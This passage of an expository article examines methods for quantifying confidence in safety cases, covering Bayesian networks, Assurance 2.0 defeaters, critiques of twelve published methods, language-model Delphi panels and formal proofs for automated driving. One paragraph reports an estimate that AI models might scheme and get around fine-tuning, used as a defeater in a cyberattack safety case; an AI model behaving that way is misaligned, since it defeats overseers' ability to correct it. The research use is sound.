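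Hafver and colleagues also mention a numerical version that gives the claim a 50% chance if the sideclaim is false. For the unreachable code, this would give 94.55%, or 95% if the static analysis were certain. They warn against using it because the results would look more precise than the assessors' knowledge can support.

### Bayesian networks

When premises depend on each other in ways that none of these formulas describes, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of the facts that affect it. When an assessor enters an observation, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the other probabilities.

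Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a program that has passed its tests. A test oracle is the means of judging whether the program's output in a test is right, and a poor oracle can pass a faulty program or fail a good one. Developers derive both the program and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake in the specification can affect both. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network from one in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007). Littlewood and Wright built the original to combine testing with formal verification, and they expected doubt about the specification to increase doubt about the oracle.

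Bloomfield and Rushby also include the testability of the specification, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to reveal whether it meets the informal requirements. They made up the following probabilities for illustration.

| Fact | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The program is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The specification is highly testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
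| The oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if testability is high, 70% if low |
| The oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if testability is high, 1% if low |
| A correct program passes | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| An incorrect program passes | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

If nobody has assessed testability, the software gives 99.49% confidence that a program that passes is correct, up from about 98.5% before the tests. An incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing, and a program that fails still has a 59% chance of being correct, since the oracle may be at fault. If the team starts testing only after finding that the specification is highly testable, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 13%. Confidence in a program that passes then rises to 99.85%, which is about 70% less doubt with no extra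 testing.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. The probabilities in the table give about 99.79% and 99.91%. The software's figures match the table only if a bad oracle passes an incorrect program about 86% of the time instead of 30%.

In a network, certainty about one premise can change confidence in another, which doesn't happen in a chain. If the team were certain that the oracle is correct, the table would give 99.95% confidence in a program that passes. Confidence in the specification would also rise, from 99% to 99.99%, before anyone ran a test, because in this model an incorrect specification almost never leads to a correct oracle.

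### Why the argument does not contain the network

The argument for the same program has these premises: the program passed its tests, the specification is correct, and the oracle is correct. Each premise connects to the claim above it, but not to the others. But the network needs arrows from the specification to the program and the oracle, and from those two to the test result. Drawing them requires knowing how the team produced each item, which the argument's structure does not show. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that building a network "requires a creative act".

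Without the network, the paper calculates confidence from the argument by averaging 97% for the passed tests, 99% for the specification and 92% for the oracle, which gives 96%. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own method, because an average suits premises that cover separate parts of a problem, and these three do not.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, argue that software can build a network from an argument. Their procedure assumes that the premises are independent given the evidence. They defend this assumption by pointing out that most published safety cases already treat premises as independent. They also ignore the chance that a conclusion is true even though one of its premises is false, which they think usually can't be estimated reliably. Confidence in the conclusion is then confidence in the reasoning multiplied by confidence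 in each premise. This allows software to handle a very large safety case, but the method gives a lower limit much like the product rule and omits the connections that make the test-oracle network useful.

There is a little evidence that experts can supply the probabilities a hand-built network needs. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners. Only one spoke well of quantified confidence, and that person had used Bayesian networks and found experts' estimates useful.

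Premises in distant branches of a safety case can also share a weakness. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after learning that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration when engineers used it to gather evidence for a finished safety case. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but nothing in the argument connected those tests. Hobbs and colleagues then took an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, and recorded details such as who produced and approved each item and what equipment they used.

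A program searched these records for suspicious patterns. It flagged a 29-page verification report that one reviewer had approved in less than three hours. That reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. If the assessors had fixed their confidence in those reports at 1, the calculation would not have shown this effect.

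## Treating claims as simply true

Assessors must eventually decide whether the tank goes into service, and they can't settle that with a percentage alone. In Assurance 2.0, they first decide, yes or no, whether the argument is sound and they can therefore accept every claim in it as true. They calculate probabilities only if the answer is yes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) introduced an early version of this approach in *Assurance 2.0*. They have since replaced most of their formulas but still assess soundness first.

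### Soundness before numbers

An argument is valid if it has a single top claim, every branch ends in evidence or an explicit assumption, and each step delivers exactly the claim that the next step uses. Software can check this. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true, which people have to judge. They read the written justification for each step and decide whether the premises and the sideclaim guarantee the conclusion, and whether the evidence establishes what the engineers infer from it.

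High confidence in a claim does not show that the evidence is good, because an assessor may have believed the claim beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log (P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false))

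The tank's relief valve opened in all 500 trials. A perfect valve would certainly do so, but a valve that sticks once in 1,000 demands would also do so about 61% of the time. A perfect valve is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce this result, so the trials hardly distinguish the two. A valve that sticks once in 100 demands would pass all 500 trials less than 1% of the time. A perfect valve is about 150 times as likely to pass them all, so the trials are strong evidence against a valve that unreliable.

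Evidence that looks strong can turn out to be worthless. In an example from 2020, a team has thoroughly checked its test oracle against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The earlier success was just as likely whether or not the oracle is sound for the new requirements, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is 0.

Judging soundness first also keeps assessors from missing a false premise because the overall confidence is high. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an argument with 20 premises, 19 strong and one very weak. If the 19 are at 95%, the other is at 5% and all have equal weight, the average is 90.5%, which looks acceptable. But no assessor would accept the premise at 5% as true, so the argument fails before anyone calculates an average. The engineers also learn which premise to work on, which they could not tell from the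 average.

### Indefeasible justification

Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard for accepting a claim from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The justification must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. The team can stop work once it has examined every credible objection and found that none would change the decision. In 2020 they conceded that, realistically, assessors can only fail to imagine information that would change the verdict, so the standard depends on how hard people have looked for it.

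A defeater can concern a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning between them, and the team can support the defeater with its own argument. Suppose an engineer objects that deposits could jam the relief valve. Until someone investigates, premise A2 and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If tests confirm the problem, the claims above A2 are still unsupported rather than false, because a system can be safe even when one argument for its safety fails. The team must then change the valve or the argument. If the tests show instead that the deposits wash away, they defeat the defeater and restore support for A2. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping both the objection and the answer on file, since a later reviewer may have the same worry.

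Looking for defeaters often makes a claim more exact. In another example from 2020, an analyst wants to infer a system's reliability from random tests and starts with the claim "Passed N tests". That claim could be true even if the system had failed several other tests, which would make the inference invalid. The analyst changes the claim to N failure-free demands in succession, with no other failures.

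People who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a second team to write a countercase, which argues against the top claim. Another source of possible defeaters is a standard that the developers did not follow, since the system may not meet some of its requirements. The number of defeaters a team has answered is a poor measure of its diligence, because trivial variations can inflate the count. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the record of the method and the care taken in using it.

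### Doubts that the assessors accept

A team cannot defeat every defeater. For example, engineers may design a system to withstand two faults and have good evidence that this is enough, but a third fault could still occur. The assessors may accept this concern as a residual doubt and then ignore it when they judge soundness. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby remarked that it is odd for assessors to become confident that there are no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some.

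They justify it by the size of the risk. The assessors must show that the chance of having wrongly dismissed a doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below an agreed threshold. They sort the doubts into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt alone exceeds the threshold. | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | Only if manageable |
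| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity. | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many such doubts together are below the threshold. | Yes |

A static analysis tool may leave warnings it cannot resolve, which people then have to review. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each review as a minor doubt and say that "10 might be OK, but not 100". If each review had an independent 1% chance of missing a real fault, ten reviews would have about a 10% chance of missing at least one, and 100 reviews about 63%. In 2022 they had given the same kind of review as a possible example of a negligible doubt, so classifying a doubt as minor or negligible depends heavily on judgement.

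### Where doubt can enter

The 2022 report works out what this approach gains. Suppose first that some step of the argument is not deductive, and assume the worst, that the top claim is then false. Now suppose that every step is deductive. If all the premises are true, the top claim must be true, so this case adds no doubt. If a premise is false, assume the worst again. The result is a limit on the doubt about the top claim:

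doubt in the top claim ≤ P(a step has a gap) + P(evidence fails to establish its claim) + P(a step is wrong or badly justified)

Bloomfield and Rushby require a team to resolve, rather than accept, any suspicion that a step is simply wrong. If the steps also have no gaps, all the remaining doubt is about the evidence, the assumptions and the sideclaims, as it was for premise A on the tank.

This simplification moves much of the doubt into the sideclaims. A team can make almost any step deductive by adding a strong enough sideclaim, but the sideclaim still has to be established. Sideclaim 1 includes the claim that the tank has only two hazards, and writing that down separately doesn't make it easier to establish. People can also mistake a step for a deductive one, as a reviewer of the seven-day shutdown could have done by overlooking the possible delays between stages.

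### Four kinds of claim

The wording of a claim affects how much an assessor commits to by accepting it as true. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four kinds of claim, which the following table illustrates with the tank.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | The code meets its specification. |
| Qualitative, about chance | The new valve is no less reliable than the old one. |
| Quantitative, about chance | The valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands. |
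| About confidence | There is 95% confidence that the valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands. |

A single safety case can contain all four. Assessors can also attach their own confidence to any claim. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is redundant for claims that are already about confidence, but it isn't always. The 95% in the last row might come from a statistical formula applied to test results, and an assessor could still doubt that the engineers ran the tests properly. The 2020 paper calculates confidence from the number of tests in one branch of the argument and deals with doubts about the test procedure in another.

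### Twenty acceptable claims

Suppose the assessors accept every claim in which they have at least 99% confidence, and also accept whatever follows deductively from the claims they have accepted. Together, these rules can make them accept conclusions that fall well below 99%, though each rule seems reasonable on its own. If two independent claims each have 99% confidence, the chance that both are true is about 98%. For 20 such claims, the chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The assessors would accept a conclusion that needs all 20, even if they had no other grounds for it and would have rejected any single premise at 82%.

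Edgington's lottery is the extreme case, because an assessor who accepts that each ticket will lose must also accept that none will win. A book's author faces the same problem in the paradox of the preface.

Requiring indefeasible justification deals with the lottery paradox. Anyone can name credible information that would change the verdict on a ticket (the result of the draw), so "this ticket will lose" fails the test however many tickets there are. The preface paradox is harder because an author who has checked every statement has no specific objection to any of them, but knows from experience that long books contain mistakes. People who write safety cases are in much the same position.

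The 2022 report gives an engineering version of the problem. Suppose regulators approve ten aircraft types, each with 90% confidence that it has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the regulators should expect one of the ten to be faulty. If the types are independent, the chance that all ten are free of critical faults is only 35%. The regulators should therefore not believe that all ten are, even though each approval may be reasonable.

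Bloomfield and Rushby had already suggested in 2020 that multiplying the confidence in 15 to 25 claims, each "high", might give "medium" confidence. If "high" means 99%, the product is 86% for 15 claims and 78% for 25. Their later method also lets a team record a general concern that it cannot connect to a particular claim, such as the author's worry about the book, but someone still has to decide how large that concern is.

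### The cost of each remedy

One remedy is to raise the threshold. To be 95% confident that all 20 claims are true, the assessors need about 99.75% confidence in each. Under the scheme of Herd and colleagues, 99% belief in the valve requires 198 successful trials and no failures, while 99.75% requires 798. The threshold also has to rise with the number of claims, reaching 99.95% for 100 claims, so a part that is good enough for a small safety case may not be good enough for a large one. This makes it harder to reuse parts, and Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to assemble much of a case from standard parts, ideally ones that experts have certified in advance.

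Another remedy is to put the probability inside the claim. "This ticket has one chance in a million of winning" is true of every ticket, and a million such claims are consistent with one ticket winning. For the tank, the engineers could claim that the valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands, rather than that it always opens. The top claim must then allow for some failures too, and the argument must include a sound theory of how the failure rates combine.

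A weaker claim is easier to believe but may not be enough for the intended use. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 of the four safety integrity levels, where higher levels are stricter. With further modelling, the team might be 99% confident that the system is better than level 2, but this helps only if level 2 is enough. Some claims also have no natural failure rate. Engineers who are unsure that their list of hazards is complete can only state in the claim how confident they are that it is.

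Assurance 2.0 mainly relies on a numerical check after the assessors have accepted the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this can reveal "weakly true" premises, accepted with less confidence than the others. Only some formulas also reveal the problem of many premises. For 20 claims, each with 99% confidence, the product rule gives 82% and the sum of doubts gives 80%, but an average still gives 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the first two as supplementary checks, partly because the results are sensitive to the number of premises. A team worried about the preface problem should therefore calculate at least one of them, even if another formula suits the argument better.

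Assessors must also decide what to do if the argument passes the logical test but the confidence number is low. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby wanted more than 90% confidence for predictions about long-run safety but admitted that their general formulas might not reach it. They expected people to make the final judgement from several considerations, including the search for defeaters and the residual doubts. Assessors can therefore reexamine an argument because its number is low, but they need not reject it. This is sensible if the formula is too pessimistic, but it also allows a team to dismiss a justified warning.

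### When "true" means probability 1

Besides reports of measurements, assessors can reasonably give probability 1 to other facts they can look up. For example, engineers who use test coverage to show that a program has no unreachable code may need to measure that coverage on the compiled program rather than the source code. Bloomfield and Rushby give the sideclaim that the engineers did this a confidence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

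Probability 1 is also correct as a supposition. An assessor may ask how risky the tank would be if the whole argument were right, and then every premise is true by assumption. But the answer is only part of the total risk. The 2025 report gives a formula for the rest:

total risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the assessors are 82% confident in the argument. If it is right, the chance of an accident in a year is one in 10,000, and if it is wrong, the chance is one in 100. The overall chance of an accident in a year is then 0.82 × 0.0001 + 0.18 × 0.01, or about 0.19%. That is about 19 times the risk they would calculate if they treated the argument as certainly right.

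In most other cases, "true" in Assurance 2.0 means only that the assessors accept the claim for this decision. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "indefeasible assurance does not amount to certainty", and since 2020 they have described their premises as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. Hafver and colleagues read them the same way. The method also requires this reading. A team may test a less critical system less thoroughly and the argument can still be sound, but Bloomfield and Rushby say the assessors should be less confident in its conclusion. Confidence in sound arguments could not differ in this way if their premises all had probability 1.

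Hafver and colleagues would let assessors assume a claim without strong evidence if someone can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. On the tank, the engineers could fit a second pressure sensor and shut the system down whenever the two readings disagree. The assessors could then assume that the reading is true without being certain of it, because the shutdown would limit the harm from many sensor faults. They would still have to consider a fault that affected both sensors in the same way.

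At the end of an Assurance 2.0 assessment, the assessors write a "sentencing statement" giving their verdict and reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest headings for it that include the doubts the assessors explored and the evidence that could have proved the case wrong. An assessor who is 97% confident in a premise can honestly sign such a statement. If the assessor later uses that premise in a calculation, they should still assign it a probability of 97%.

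## The case against trusting the numbers

A calculated confidence of 95% is useful only if safety cases that score 95% turn out to be right more often than those that score 80%. Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence of this and found very little (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016).

Graydon and Holloway collected twelve published methods. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one uses a weighted average. The only support offered for most of them was a worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each example where they could, then changed it in a way that should have clearly affected the result, such as making one piece of evidence very weak. They kept as close as they could to the original weights and formulas so that nobody could blame a strange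 result on misuse of the method.

Nine of the twelve methods gave an implausible result for at least one variation. Graydon and Holloway could not test the other three. They had no example they could reproduce for two of them, and they did not understand the third method's example well enough to vary it.

A method with a known counterexample may still be right most of the time, but its supporters need evidence that it is right often enough. Only two of the twelve methods had any. For one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments and compared their answers with the results of the method's formulas. The two typically differed by about one step on the rating scale, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But the experimenters had used the same answers to tune the formulas, and the students may have been wrong. For the other method,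 13 of the 21 safety experts who watched a presentation on it agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The assessor divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as in the scheme of Herd and colleagues. Belief plus uncertainty is called plausibility, the value belief would reach if further evidence resolved all the uncertainty in the claim's favour.

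Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, whose method is one of the twelve, give the example of a claim that a hazard is sufficiently rare. A fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, gives 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. Tests give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine the two sources, the assessor treats them as independent and multiplies each pair of numbers:

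| | Tests: belief 0.5 | Tests: disbelief 0.2 | Tests: uncertainty 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysis: belief 0.7** | 0.35 | 0.14 (conflict) | 0.21 |
| **Analysis: disbelief 0.1** | 0.05 (conflict) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **Analysis: uncertainty 0.2** | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The three cells that favour the claim add up to 0.66. The rule discards the two cells in which the sources contradict each other and divides the others by their total, 0.81. The combined belief is 0.66 ÷ 0.81, or 0.815, with 0.111 disbelief and 0.074 uncertainty.

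A single combined score can hide a conflict in the evidence that engineers ought to investigate. Graydon and Holloway show this with an airport X-ray machine, using a related rule from another of the methods. They suppose that a proof that the source code meets its specification gives 0.95 belief that the software works as intended, and that a failed test gives 0.95 disbelief. Combining the two gives 0.49 of each. Adding a weak code inspection that finds no problem changes this to 0.51 belief and 0.47 disbelief. Belief in the safety of the whole machine is 0.91, because the machine also has a timer that can cut off the radiation. But the test may have failed because someone set a compiler option incorrectly, and neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal that. The engineers need to find out why the test failed, however much other evidence they have.

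### One bad proof among 21 hazards

Ayoub and colleagues combine claims about separate hazards by averaging the belief in each. Graydon and Holloway extended Ayoub's example to 21 hazards. Belief that the engineers have eliminated the hazard is 0.8 for each of the first 20, based on a formal proof, and 0.815 for the last, so the combined belief is 0.801.

They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises for one hazard into the theorem prover, so that the proof did not show what it was meant to. Belief that the engineers had eliminated that hazard fell to 0.05, but the average fell only to 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues appear to accept a safety case if belief is much higher than uncertainty, and this one would still qualify.

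The averaging causes this problem, so it would also occur with ordinary probabilities. Treating proofs as certain premises would make it worse. If the assessors had missed the mistake and given all 20 proofs a confidence of 1, the average would have been 99.1%.

Multiplication does not mask a weak premise in this way, but Graydon and Holloway object to its results too. Suppose an assessor using Cyra and Górski's method is certain that the engineers have controlled four of a system's 20 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and has high confidence about the other three. The method gives "very low" confidence in the system, the same rating as for a system with almost no evidence about one hazard. Many small doubts can add up to a large one, as in the preface paradox, so the result is less implausible than Graydon and Holloway suggest. A better objection is that the rating does not distinguish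 between one serious gap and many small doubts, which call for different responses.

### Splitting a hazard

Engineers have some freedom in how they divide hazards. Suppose an assessor gives two hazards equal weight and is 95% confident that the engineers have controlled the first and 50% confident about the second. The average confidence is 72.5%. If the engineers list the first hazard as ten hazards, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system and the evidence are the same.

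Graydon and Holloway found this effect in three of the methods. One, by Yamamoto, rates claims from −2 to 2. In their example, an engineer thinks that one of ten hazards is probably not under control, yet the rating for safety is 1.85. Describing the other nine hazards as a single hazard lowers the rating to 1.25.

They made a mistake when they applied the same test to Ayoub and colleagues' method. Merging 19 of the 21 hazards should lower the average from 0.765 to 0.555, but they report 0.079, apparently because they divided by the original 21 hazards instead of the three left after merging. They concluded that merging the hazards would make the safety case unacceptable, but with the correct figure it would probably still pass, because belief remains far above uncertainty.

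An assessor can avoid the problem by dividing a hazard's weight whenever the team divides the hazard. In the two-hazard example, each of the ten new hazards would have a weight of 5%, and the average would stay at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby's weights work like this, because each is a share of the total concerns. The counterexample is therefore an objection to equal weights, not to all averages. But someone still has to justify the weights, and according to Graydon and Holloway, the papers behind these methods explain the weights only by example.

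### A hazard list that hardly matters

Another of the twelve methods, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network. In their example, a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.460% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. According to the network, an assessor who was almost sure that the engineers had missed a hazard should still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

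The cause is a table of probabilities in the network, which Zhao and colleagues themselves called "very arbitrary". The table gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list of hazards is incomplete. If it gave them no chance in that case, the network would yield 0.90 × 0.001, or 0.09%.

The fault is therefore in the input, not in Bayesian networks themselves, and the example shows how hard a bad input is to notice. With 85% confidence in the list, the corrected table would give 76.5% instead of 89.5%. Both figures look reasonable, so a single worked example would not reveal the mistake.

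### A lower limit on confidence

Nešić and colleagues designed their method, which gives a lower limit much like the product rule, partly to deal with these counterexamples. They tested it on variations of one of Graydon and Holloway's safety cases:

| Variation | Lower limit on confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, all evidence present | 0.81 |
| 20 hazards, all evidence present | 0.56 |
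| 2 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |
| 20 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, very doubtful hazard list | 0.063 |

The method handles weak premises well. When evidence for one hazard is missing, the result falls to a tenth of its previous value, because Nešić and colleagues gave the affected claim a confidence of 0.1 and changed nothing else.

It deals less well with splitting one hazard into several. When evidence was missing for one hazard, Nešić and colleagues found a confidence of 0.08 with 2 hazards and 0.057 with 20, and considered these close enough. Both figures are so low that the difference hardly matters. With all the evidence present, the figures are 0.81 and 0.56, a difference that could change a decision. They argue that a system with 20 imperfectly controlled hazards deserves less confidence than a system with two. This is reasonable if the extra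 hazards are real, but not if the team has only divided one hazard into 19. To keep the same overall confidence, assessors who were 98% confident about the original hazard would need to be about 99.9% confident about each of 19 independent parts.

Nešić and colleagues call the lower limit tight because they assume that a conclusion is very unlikely to be true if one of its premises is false. This assumption is doubtful, because a safe system can have a flawed safety case. If the lower limit is 0.56, there is a 44% chance that a premise or the reasoning is wrong, and their method leaves out those cases. If the system were safe in half of them, confidence in its safety should be 78%.

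The tests also show only that the results move in the right direction. Nešić and colleagues chose some of the inputs to make the starting figure similar to Graydon and Holloway's. They left to future work how high the lower limit must be, and suggested calibrating it on the safety case of a system already known to be safe.

### Rejecting unsound arguments first

Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby expect Graydon and Holloway's criticism not to apply to Assurance 2.0, because its assessors calculate confidence only for arguments they have already judged sound, and because its formulas are conservative.

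This does deal with the most striking counterexamples, because assessors who knew about the mistaken proof or the incomplete hazard list would reject them before calculating anything. It also limits how weak a premise can be when it enters the average. If assessors reject any premise below 90%, and one of 21 premises is at 90% while the others are at 99%, the average is 98.6%. That still overstates confidence in a claim that needs all 21, because the product is only about 74%.

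But the reply shifts much of the problem to judging whether a premise is true. Graydon and Holloway's examples assume that the assessor already knows which evidence is weak. In a real project, the assessors might not notice that the theorem prover had the wrong premises. They would then accept the proof as sound and give it a high number. Checking soundness first prevents a formula from hiding a weakness the assessors know about, but finding one they have missed requires a search for defeaters.

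Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how weighty the evidence must be before assessors may accept a claim, and suppose this is because the answer depends on the system and how dangerous it is. Two teams could therefore follow the same method, disagree about whether a premise held with 85% confidence counts as true, and reach opposite decisions.

Graydon and Holloway give another counterexample, in which a checklist leads assessors to accept a hazard log they should reject. Under one method, assessors answer four questions about the log, including whether the people who wrote and checked it were independent and whether there is information about their competence. If two engineers with a long record of incompetence worked independently and attended the right training, the assessors would confidently answer yes to every question, because a record of incompetence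 is still information about competence. A yes-or-no assessment of soundness could fail in the same way if assessors only checked that the required documents existed.

### Where the numbers come from

Even a perfect formula needs good estimates for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for these estimates. Engineers have failure records for many kinds of hardware, but they generally lack records of how often a given type of evidence leads to a true safety claim. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantified confidence. Some doubted that a single number could reliably summarise the evidence for a claim.

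Nešić and colleagues suggest using experiments that measure how many faults testing, code review and static analysis find. But confidence that no faults remain depends on how many there were to begin with as well as on the share that a method finds, so an assessor needs to estimate both. Suppose a review has a 90% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others. If the program had one fault, there is a 90% chance that none is left. If it had ten, the chance is only 35%.

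Experiments on software cannot help with claims about what people will do, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable AI system. Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method for such claims. In this method, a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of the panel's answers after each round.

### Language models in place of experts

Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, took the place of human experts. The copies were assigned 40 different roles, such as a macroeconomist or a futurist specialising in technology. They gave estimates in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was a weighted average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

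To test the procedure, Barrett and colleagues took 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the test. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the website's users, which is surprising because the users' forecasts were the last ones made before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's information ended.

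A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, someone who gave every question a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers would be yes. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better calibration to its forecasts being less extreme than the human ones. A score that also rewards forecasters for separating likely events from unlikely ones would be a better test.

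The panel's agreement is also weak evidence that it is right. All 50 members are copies of one model trained on the same data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Giving more weight to copies that rarely change their answers also favors those that stick to wrong answers. Disagreement may be more informative, since the copies tended to differ more on questions they got wrong, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

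Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters for a safety case about cyberattacks. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, models scheming and getting around fine-tuning (further training to change their behaviour), received 19%. Across ten runs of the procedure, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

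They see this consistency as a benefit. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a method which always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but nobody can look up whether a defeater such as "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" came true, because its wording leaves out how many attacks and for how long. The estimates also varied between runs by six to ten times the 0.7 percentage points of doubt permitted in each of the seven parts of the cyberattack argument, though they might vary less for claims that are nearly certain.

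A stronger model might forecast better, and Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts. Either kind of panel would still need to be tested on safety claims themselves. Graydon and Holloway propose comparing calculated confidence with accident records, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Claims lower down in a safety case would provide more data, such as how often engineers later find faults in code that assessors had judged correct.

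Very high confidence takes a long record to check. Suppose an assessor gives 99.3% confidence to each of 100 independent claims, and all of them turn out to be true. This would happen about half the time if 99.3% were accurate, but also about 13% of the time if the right figure were 98%. If an argument depends on seven such claims, that error would lower confidence in the whole argument from about 95% to 87%.

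## Whether a proof about a model can be a certain premise about a system

A machine-checked proof establishes a claim that is not a forecast, so assessors do not need a long record of similar claims before they believe it. But the proof is about a model, while the top claim of a safety case is about a machine in use. Whether a proof can supply a premise that is certain therefore depends on whether the premise describes the model or the machine.

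### The case for certainty

"The model satisfies the specification" is a mathematical statement. Like "17 is prime", it is true or false whatever happens in the world. A proof covers all of the model's behaviour, including rare combinations of timing that no tester would think to try.

Supporters rely on the proof checker to catch any mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense when writing the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the language model has to try again. The checker is a small program, which its developers have verified. An assessor can then reasonably give the proved claim a confidence of 1, as with a plain report of a measurement. Some researchers prefer a figure slightly below 1, in case the checker has a fault.

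Supporters also need to show that a proof about the model applies to the system. They argue that if the model covers everything the system can do, and the specification allows everything the model can do, then the specification allows everything the system can do. The proof establishes that the specification allows everything the model can do, but engineers need other evidence that the model covers the system.

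A model can include everything the system does without being exact. Suppose the model of the tank lets the sensor read up to 2% too high or too low and lets the valve take up to three seconds to open. A proof then applies to every sensor and valve within those limits, and nobody has to know how the errors vary within them. Engineers call such a model a conservative over-approximation, because it allows more behaviour than the real system shows.

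### A car that must not hit pedestrians

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply this reasoning to a self-driving car with three components. The sensing component estimates where a pedestrian is, the planning component decides how hard to brake, and the acting component carries out the decision. These components form a feedback loop with the road, which makes some faults hard to find by testing. For example, it is a mistake for the car to decide to pass a pedestrian who is standing too close to the road, but the mistake has no visible result unless the pedestrian steps out.

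Krook and colleagues model each component separately, along with the environment:

| Part | What the model assumes |
|---|---|
| Planning | Whenever the situation is not safe, the car requests its hardest braking. |
| Sensing | Within the sensor's range, the estimated distance to the pedestrian is too long by at most a fixed tolerance, and a pedestrian ahead of the car never appears to be behind it. |
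| Acting | For any request within the car's limits, the actual acceleration exceeds the requested one by at most a fixed tolerance. |
| Environment | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's sideways speed stays between zero and a fixed maximum. |

The specification is that the car never hits a pedestrian. The models are deliberately simple, and Krook and colleagues assume a proof exists rather than constructing one. In their safety case, they treat this proof as sufficient evidence that the models together satisfy the specification, and they offer no other evidence for it.

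Their original requirement, however, is a probability. They use Swedish accident data to derive an acceptable average time between collisions, which is 100,000 hours of driving for impacts below 10 km/h and a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. They assume that a pedestrian gets in the car's way about once every 1,000 hours on a 50 km/h urban road. The car may therefore have an impact below 10 km/h in at most 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%, of these encounters.

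To get from "never" to 1%, they consider what must have happened if the car does hit someone. The proof rules out a collision as long as every model holds, so at least one component must have broken its model. Suppose sensing does so in at most 0.5% of encounters, planning in 0.2% and acting in 0.3%. If the assumption about the environment holds, then:

P(collision) ≤ 0.5% + 0.2% + 0.3% = 1%

This is the sum of doubts again, with failure rates in place of an assessor's doubts, so the failures need not be independent.

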